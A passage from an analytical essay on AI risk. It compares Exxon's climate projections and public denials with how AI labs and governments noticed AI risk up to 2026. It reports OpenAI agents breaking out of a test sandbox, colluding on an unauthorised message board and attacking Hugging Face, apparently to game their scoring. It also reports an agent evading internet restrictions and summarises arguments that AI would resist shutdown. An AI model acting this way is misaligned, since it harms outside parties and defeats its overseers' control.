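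implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection counted as accurate if its difference from the observations was not statistically significant. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 the second. Grouping projections from the same graph or table left 12 groups, of which 10 passed the first test and nine the second. These pass rates give the study's headline figure of 63–83%.

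Projections with wide margins of error pass such tests more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 academic and government models. On average, Exxon's projections predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the independent models. The earliest projection, from 1977, was the worst, predicting far too much warming and scoring below zero on the second measure. But a projection from a 1982 briefing, which circulated widely among Exxon's managers, scored 82% on warming per decade.

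In public, the company's leaders dismissed such models. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation." His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, though Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. The company had also correctly estimated, in documents from 1979 to 1985, that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, yet in 2004 it still said that uncertainty prevented objective judgements about the human role.

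ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023), a company spokesman said that ExxonMobil's understanding developed along with everyone else's, and that critics had misrepresented "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. He told Scientific American that the company had made more than 50 peer-reviewed publications available to the public. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes its critics as part of a coordinated campaign by activists and Rockefeller charities to stigmatise the company.

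Some of this criticism is fair. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2023 study, and two of its three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But anyone can repeat the scoring from public documents and temperature records. Supran also told the Senate that ExxonMobil had never disputed how he and his colleagues classified its statements. The company's published papers show that it wasn't keeping all its science secret, but they don't explain why its chief executives contradicted that science.

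*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that Exxon won a court case in 2019. New York's attorney general had accused the company of misleading investors about how it planned for the costs of future climate rules. The ruling did not settle whether Exxon's statements about climate science were honest.

### Why knowing was not enough

Revelle and Charney both advised the White House at its request, and Hansen worked for the government. In the timing condition, the date of awareness (N) was early, but the lag before effective action (L) was extremely long. The lag was partly because, as Guest points out, people who see a danger may still prefer the benefits, and cheap energy was valuable to almost everyone.

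The costs of cutting emissions also fell heavily on a few industries, while the benefits were spread thinly. Suppose a law would cost ten companies $1 billion each and save 100 million households $150 each. The country would gain $5 billion overall, but each company could justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat the law, while few households would spend an afternoon supporting it. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. The problem is worse for climate change because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born. Voters also faced costs, such as higher petrol and heating prices, so politicians had reasons to hesitate even without pressure from companies.

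To block climate policy, its opponents only had to make the science seem too uncertain to act on. An Exxon memo from 1988, the year of Hansen's testimony, proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions. Companies could also pay others to raise doubts. The Cato Institute, a think tank with ExxonMobil funding, published a report in 2004 claiming that scientists who expected cooling had "the upper hand" thirty years earlier. But a review of the scientific papers from 1965 to 1977 found that only about 14% had predicted cooling. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, said it was concerned about ExxonMobil's funding of groups that misrepresented the evidence, though it had never objected to the company paying for research.

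It is hard to say how long this organised doubt delayed action. European governments faced less of it and did better at limiting emissions in the 1990s, but they were also lucky. Germany closed inefficient factories in the former East, and Britain was already switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons.

Governments also had to bargain with one another. Let *D* be the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, *s* the share of it that one country suffers, and *C* that country's cost of avoiding the tonne. The world gains from the cut whenever D > C, but a country looking only after itself will make it only if

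s × D > C.

A country that suffers 2% of the damage from climate change has reason to spend at most $2 of its own money to prevent $100 of worldwide harm. A treaty can fix this if every country joins and complies, but countries disagreed about who should pay. Rich countries had caused most of the past emissions, while emissions in poorer countries were growing quickly. The ozone negotiators had an easier task because only a few companies made CFCs and most of them could sell substitutes.

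The harm was also slow to appear, as the Charney report had warned, so people would have had to act before they could see most of the harm they were trying to prevent. Ordinary financial planning gives little weight to distant harm. A company that discounts the future at 5% a year values $100 of damage fifty years away at about $9 today. At 1%, it would value the same damage at about $61.

### What the early warnings gained

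The warnings did lead to research and institutions that later negotiators could build on. Scientists continued the measurements in Hawaii that Revelle's group had wanted, which gave later researchers a reliable record of rising carbon dioxide. In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments, and in 1995 it reported that scientists had detected a human effect on the climate. The 1992 convention made countries report their emissions and meet regularly, and governments negotiated both Kyoto and the 2015 Paris Agreement under it.

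Early advocates deserve only some of the credit. Governments had begun planning the IPCC before Hansen testified, and the hot, dry summer helped him get attention by making a slow problem feel immediate. Hansen said that warming would make such extremes more likely, but he did not claim that greenhouse gases had caused that year's drought.

Writers disagree about how close the early advocates came to success. In *Losing Earth* (2018), the journalist Nathaniel Rich argues that the United States nearly led the world to a binding treaty between 1979 and 1989, before industry had organised against one. He largely blames people's reluctance to make sacrifices now for the distant future. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway put more blame on a small group of politically connected scientists, some of whom had earlier helped the tobacco industry dispute evidence that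 smoking was harmful. If Rich is right, slightly more pressure before opponents organised might have been enough, but Oreskes and Conway's account implies that advocates also needed a plan for dealing with those opponents.

### Is AI more likely to bring action?

Sinick's point that leaders have a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster applies much less to climate change. A 60-year-old senator listening to Hansen in 1988 could expect to die before the worst of the warming, and much of the harm would fall on poorer countries. Smaller AI disasters could also get leaders' attention quickly, because a cyberattack can shut down a bank or a ministry in hours. Governments could regulate a handful of leading AI developers much more easily than change how billions of people heat their homes and travel.

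But the rewards for ignoring the danger are larger and more immediate too. AI developers lobby governments as oil companies did, but oil companies were defending an existing business, while AI developers hope to automate much of the world's work. Burning less coal may raise a country's electricity prices, but stopping AI development may leave it behind its rivals in intelligence gathering and weapons. Climate policy has no close equivalent to the race Miller describes between the American and Chinese militaries, because a country gains only a modest advantage over its rivals by emitting more.

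Opponents of AI regulation also have less need to manufacture doubt, because no estimate of the danger from AI is as well supported as Charney's 3°C, and experts honestly disagree about how large the danger is. In this respect, officials dealing with AI in 2026 are closer to Johnson's position in 1965 than to Bush's in 1988. Unlike Exxon's chief executives, some leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the danger, but they have kept building more powerful systems.

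Delay could also be much more harmful with AI. Warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a climate treaty adopted twenty years late can still prevent a lot of harm. If people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, rules adopted even a month later will be useless.

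## How did the leading AI companies come to know of the risk?

The founders of DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous before they had anything to sell. Exxon, by contrast, was already one of the world's largest oil companies when its scientists began to warn it about climate change. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that every early AI lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". He had meant to be tactful about comparing them with Robert Oppenheimer, but they brought up the comparison themselves. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis liked to point out that his first London office was beside the crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

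### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already knew the case for worry well. He had completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In 2011 he described AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He said he did not know how likely human extinction was within about a year of that ("Maybe 5%, maybe 50%") and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

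Legg thought too few people were aware of the danger, but he wasn't sure that wider awareness would help. He feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem in making AI safe before building it, since nobody yet understood how such a machine would work. Suleyman later gave a simpler defence of building it, telling the New York Times that the goal was to reduce AI's downsides rather than to stop or pause it (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*, an investigation based on more than 80 interviews).

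DeepMind found its first major investor through people who worried about AI. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose firm then invested about $2.25 million. Mallaby says Hassabis and Thiel first met at the Singularity conference in San Francisco, where Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Both accounts could be right, since Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference. Mallaby thinks nobody else would have been "crazy enough" to fund an AI start-up then. If so, the small group warning about AI helped create one of the leading companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, invested in later rounds.

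Hassabis passed the worry on to Elon Musk in about 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept these conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in early 2014 for about $650 million. Mallaby gives a different reason why Facebook was turned down. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis tested Zuckerberg over dinner by praising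 augmented reality and 3D printing, and found him as excited about those as about AI. Hassabis also wanted Google's computers. The founders' concern about AI therefore shaped the terms of the sale, but may not have decided which company bought DeepMind.

The conditions gave DeepMind less protection than its founders had hoped. The new board first met in August 2015, at SpaceX. A book review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quotes his account of Hassabis's anger at Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who heard DeepMind's plans at that meeting and then helped start a rival. In February 2025 Google dropped its own published promise not to develop AI for weapons.

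Awareness at DeepMind did not automatically spread to the rest of Google either. The reviewer took from Mallaby's book that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was somewhat short-sighted about AI's potential around 2017, and that Google's founders understood it better but were no longer active enough to make up for that.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

The best-known statement of the concern is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. Whatever its goal, the machine would usually have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, since both would help it succeed. If one machine became much more capable than people and other machines before anyone had learned to give it suitable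 goals, people might never be able to correct the mistake.

Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Neuron Makers* notes that he had made similar remarks before, and credits Bostrom with giving this unease a structure and a vocabulary. Hassabis had warned Musk about AI roughly two years earlier, so the book probably strengthened a belief Musk already held.

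Bostrom's book may have mattered more to Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman* says that both Altman and Musk met Bostrom in 2015.

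In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. All three founders of DeepMind came, as did Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google who would co-found OpenAI. An open letter from the conference called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave $10 million to fund such research. The letter did not call for anyone to slow down, and signing it committed people to very little. Thousands signed, including many leading researchers, who could now express concern about AI without seeming odd.

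Not everyone who understood the argument shared the concern. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, he and Larry Page, who then ran Google, argued about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning, and he did not see this as a disaster. When Musk objected that it would doom humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

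### The OpenAI emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the OpenAI founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to "stop humanity from developing AI", and that the answer was almost definitely no. Since he thought it would happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

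A month later Altman sent a plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would reduce the conflict of interest. In November he proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He had also been preparing a public letter on regulation, but suggested releasing it only once the lab was running.

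The founders wrote these emails privately and at the time, so they are better evidence of motive than interviews given years later. But Altman was also trying to win over Musk, who was very rich and who he knew was afraid of AI, so he had a reason to emphasise safety. Musk's motives are also hard to separate, because he feared what AI might do but was angry at losing DeepMind to Google as well. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

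OpenAI launched in December 2015 and promised to spread AI widely. Within days Alexander published a blog post arguing that open publication could be dangerous. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI can improve itself very quickly, then publishing everything helps the least careful person with enough computers. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance, whose name is redacted in the published emails, sent the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within an hour that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that not sharing the science would be "totally OK". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

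An outside critic's argument reached the people in charge of OpenAI in just over two weeks. They accepted much of it, but it did not change what they were doing at the time. Greg Brockman planned to tell *Wired* that March that the company might later hold back dangerous technology, so the founders were not hiding the idea. But the launch announcement did not mention that one reason for openness was hiring.

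The arrangement to keep money and safety apart lasted only a few years. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it, and the lab needed a new source of money. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on its GPT-3 language model, had written about AI accidents before he joined the company. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on which he was a lead author, explained how a machine might pursue the wrong goal or cheat to meet the goal it was given. He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken up AI risk as a cause.

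According to Metz and colleagues, Amodei disliked the commercial direction of the Microsoft deal, and he and others asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, about 15 people left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied leaving over the Microsoft deal and said it was more productive to carry out his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's. Either way, Anthropic's founders already took the danger seriously and did not trust OpenAI's leaders to handle it as they would.

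These three companies did not discover the risk independently. Yudkowsky helped Hassabis meet an investor, Hassabis warned Musk, Musk founded OpenAI with Altman, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Alton's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This is good evidence that early advocates reached the people who mattered, but we can infer very little from it about what AI companies would have noticed unaided. Legg might have worried in any case, since he was writing a thesis on superintelligent machines. For the others, it is hard to separate what they worked out themselves from what they learned from friends and books.

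### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta, formerly Facebook, comes closer to showing how a company behaves when its leaders are not convinced early on. Zuckerberg knew about Musk's fears, but in 2016 he called them "hysterical" and said that AI seemed much less likely to cause a disaster than widespread disease or violence. LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was unconvinced too. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Zuckerberg and LeCun did not sign it.

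On 22 November 2026 Wang, who had joined Meta the year before, published a much darker view. He wrote in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He also criticised the industry's "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be made safe.

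Wang relied mostly on recent results. He pointed to progress since December 2024 in mathematics, programming and hacking, and above all to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced the proof two days earlier after working with the company's Claude model. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cites a report in *Scientific American* that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang inferred that AI research, which he considers much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, would soon be automated.

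This fits the view that visible progress eventually alarms people who were not persuaded by arguments, but Meta's personnel had also changed. Wang was not at the company in 2016, and LeCun had since left. Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down. Wang also did not reach his view in isolation, since he acknowledged in a follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that leaders of other labs had already said much of it. If Meta is an example of late awareness, Wang's warning came about ten years after Zuckerberg's dismissal, at a time when Wang thought that choices over the next year would have great consequences.

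Chinese companies heard the warnings early too. The search company Baidu quickly saw the technology's value. In 2012 it offered Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students $12 million to join, then bid for them in an auction until Hinton stopped it at $44 million and chose Google. In March 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, interviewed Musk and Bill Gates at a conference in Boao, China, where Musk discussed the danger of AI and Gates recommended *Superintelligence*. But Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said the same month that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

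DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, also set out to build AGI. In early interviews he talked mainly about curiosity, original research and sharing models openly. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and that December 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed similar Chinese ones. Signing shows that a company has heard of the danger, but it is weak evidence that the company is convinced of it, especially where the state expects companies to cooperate. Much less is publicly known about what these founders believed than about what Altman or Musk did.

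### What the knowledge changed

When Hinton was working at Google, Bostrom asked him why he was doing AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Founders who knew of the danger mostly went ahead too, concluding that they should be the ones to build the technology. Their knowledge affected how they built it more than whether they built it.

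The companies were at first cautious about releasing models. By late 2022, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot similar to ChatGPT. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, and Hassabis called it war.

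Companies then began to write rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025. Each company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises certain safeguards if a model has one. These rules affect releases. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest risk category for hacking, and it began releasing the model two days later. But Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities.

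Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence. But at most one company can be significantly ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted this rule, it would bind only the leader, or nobody if the race were close.

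### Acting alone and acting together

Despite this, companies did pause some work voluntarily in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within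 its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions cost money and delayed work, so they are stronger evidence than statements. They are also what we would expect from Christiano's argument about commercial incentives, because few customers want a model that attacks strangers. OpenAI's founders had discussed the danger to humanity in 2015, but the company announced these pauses only after its own systems had misbehaved. Years of early concern may still have helped by giving the company safety staff and a framework to use when that happened.

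Some employees wanted their companies to go further. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used nearly the same words for the title of his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Governments cooperate globally.

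Anthropic committed to the first step alone, while the second and third by definition need other people. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, posted "Dario is right". Neither man committed to slowing down if others carried on. Evaluators may notice a danger sooner, but their presence does not oblige a company to stop.

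Zuckerberg cited Meta's own restraint in delaying its Muse model for months over safety and security concerns. He has also called on all labs, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than to make AI improve itself. This would slow self-improvement if every lab complied, but it would be easier for a company that earns its money from billions of users than for one that sells the most advanced models. Wang called for "meaningfully different actions" from the whole industry. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

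The leaders of the other companies also tend to describe the danger as a shared problem. Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it was a risk "that if we all work together we can address". Hassabis, in a talk described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up. These appeals are sensible if no company can make AI safe alone, but they also let each company continue until the others agree. At the end of September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety.

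In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. He points out that the companies themselves are telling governments there is a good chance that success would end human life. Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's company arguably reaches Level 2 on Segerie's scale, because it funds a lot of safety research. The pauses of 2026 were costly enough to reach Level 3 for weeks at a time, but no leading developer had promised to stop building more powerful models if its rivals continued.

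## When did governments notice, and how far has it gone?

Governments were interested in AI years before they were much concerned about losing control of it. From 2016 onwards, many published AI strategies, which dealt mainly with research funding, jobs, privacy and military competition. When officials mentioned extreme risk at all, they usually wrote only a paragraph about it.

### Before 2023

In October 2016 Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, along with a plan for federal research. A report on automation and the economy followed in December. The October report briefly discussed extreme risk, explaining how an AI that could design better AI might set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people with machines they could neither understand nor control. The White House agreed with most experts in industry that general AI was at least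 decades away, and decided that the long-term worry should have little effect on current policy. It reasoned that, whether or not a government believed these fears, it should do almost the same things for the time being, such as making existing systems safer and paying for long-term research. The report also recommended that the government watch for milestones suggesting that general AI was getting closer.

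On Segerie's scale, the White House was at Level 0. It knew that serious people were worried, but it was not convinced. Obama joked to *Wired* that somebody would just have to stay close to the power cord. His officials had some help in reaching even this level, from a public workshop on the safety and control of AI that the White House had held that June.

Other governments were no further along. In 2017 the European Parliament noted that AI might eventually surpass human intellectual capacity, but it did so in a resolution mostly about who should pay when robots cause harm. China's AI plan of the same year was mainly about leading the world in the technology. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, Britain promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but the strategy was mostly a plan for economic growth. The European Commission's first draft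 of the AI Act, also from 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

### The rise of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

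The British government changed its mind fastest. In March 2023 it published a white paper that promised light regulation and no new regulator, and barely touched on extreme risk. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies. In November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models for such dangers.

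President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October that required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human control through deception. But most of the order dealt with other issues such as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

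Congress also paid attention, though mostly to AI in general. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Representative Seth Magaziner recalls Nancy Pelosi telling him in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. His account doesn't make clear whether she meant jobs, China or extinction. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force, which produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. All 24 members supported the recommendations, but Congress never turned them into a general AI safety law.

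In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament. EU negotiators then added rules to the AI Act for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act came into force in August 2024, and these duties began a year later. A code of practice explains how companies can comply and lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

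China signed the Bletchley declaration, although its own 2023 rules for generative AI were mainly about what chatbots may tell the public. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee warned in a voluntary safety framework that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. That November, Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

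### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley AI Safety Summit, now called the AI Action Summit. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, uses the change of name in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* to show how quickly interest in AI safety had faded. She quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's final statement, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

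Whittlestone suggests several reasons for the change, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense that countries were competing over AI. None of these reasons depends on a flaw in the argument for extreme risk. In the United States, a new president was enough to undo the main measure.

The timing condition, N + L ≤ W, assumes that a measure stays in force once a government has adopted it. Biden's reporting rules arrived early but lasted less than fifteen months. Early action helps only if the measure survives changes of government and is still in force when the danger comes.

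Trump also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" ones, and asked them to consider withholding some grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers in both parties. The Senate had already rejected a similar idea in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to drop a House Republican proposal to block most state AI rules for ten years.

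Concern about extreme risk was growing in Congress while the White House moved away from it. At a House committee hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the machines were a form of AGI and that the scene should be "a wake-up call for Congress" (US Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes other members at the hearing. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system. Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that what they had heard had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members."

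But the committee's subject was competition with China, and Krishnamoorthi went straight from talking about AI to talking about the Chinese government. He said China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI" and "We cannot let this happen." After a hearing like this, a member can be afraid of AI and also more determined to build it first.

### From Mythos to the Hugging Face attack

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not revive the interest of 2023. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who reported afterwards that people in global policy circles consider it rather impolite to talk about very powerful AI, and that many of them regard AGI as an American imperialist idea. This suggests that some officials who seem unaware of the arguments about AI risk have heard them but distrust the people making them.

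In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, a group of House members met behind closed doors to discuss AI. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the invited experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction," according to an Associated Press account republished by Rep. Min's office. One of them, Robert Atkinson, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't deal with the national security concerns.

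In early June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluations of the most advanced models and gave the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This appears to be Executive Order 14409, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, but includes measures on national security. In August the government introduced a voluntary security review for models before release. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, its terms were unclear and industry observers doubted it would have much force.

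The most serious incident so far came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code and models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

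Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That delay counts against the hope that companies will notice a loss of control early and warn everyone else. Still, the attack was a fairly clear warning, because the agents attacked a real company without being told to.

Members of Congress had bills ready within days. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut it down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that month. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent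 catastrophic risk." Alex LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the incidents made lawmakers more worried about developers losing control of their models.

### The alarm of September

Widespread alarm in Congress came nearly eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, posted on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had resigned after four months at Anthropic and given up his shares in the company. Several of his former colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him.

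Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a federal AI agency like those for aircraft and nuclear power. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for much technology policy, called it "scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

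Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the same article, thought this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be true of many politicians, but senators had the opportunity in July 2023, when the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about catastrophic risk before a Senate subcommittee. Others had already made Coxon's argument too, but unlike most earlier witnesses, he had just given up a job and a large sum of money over it, and he was speaking two months after the kind of accident he was warning about.

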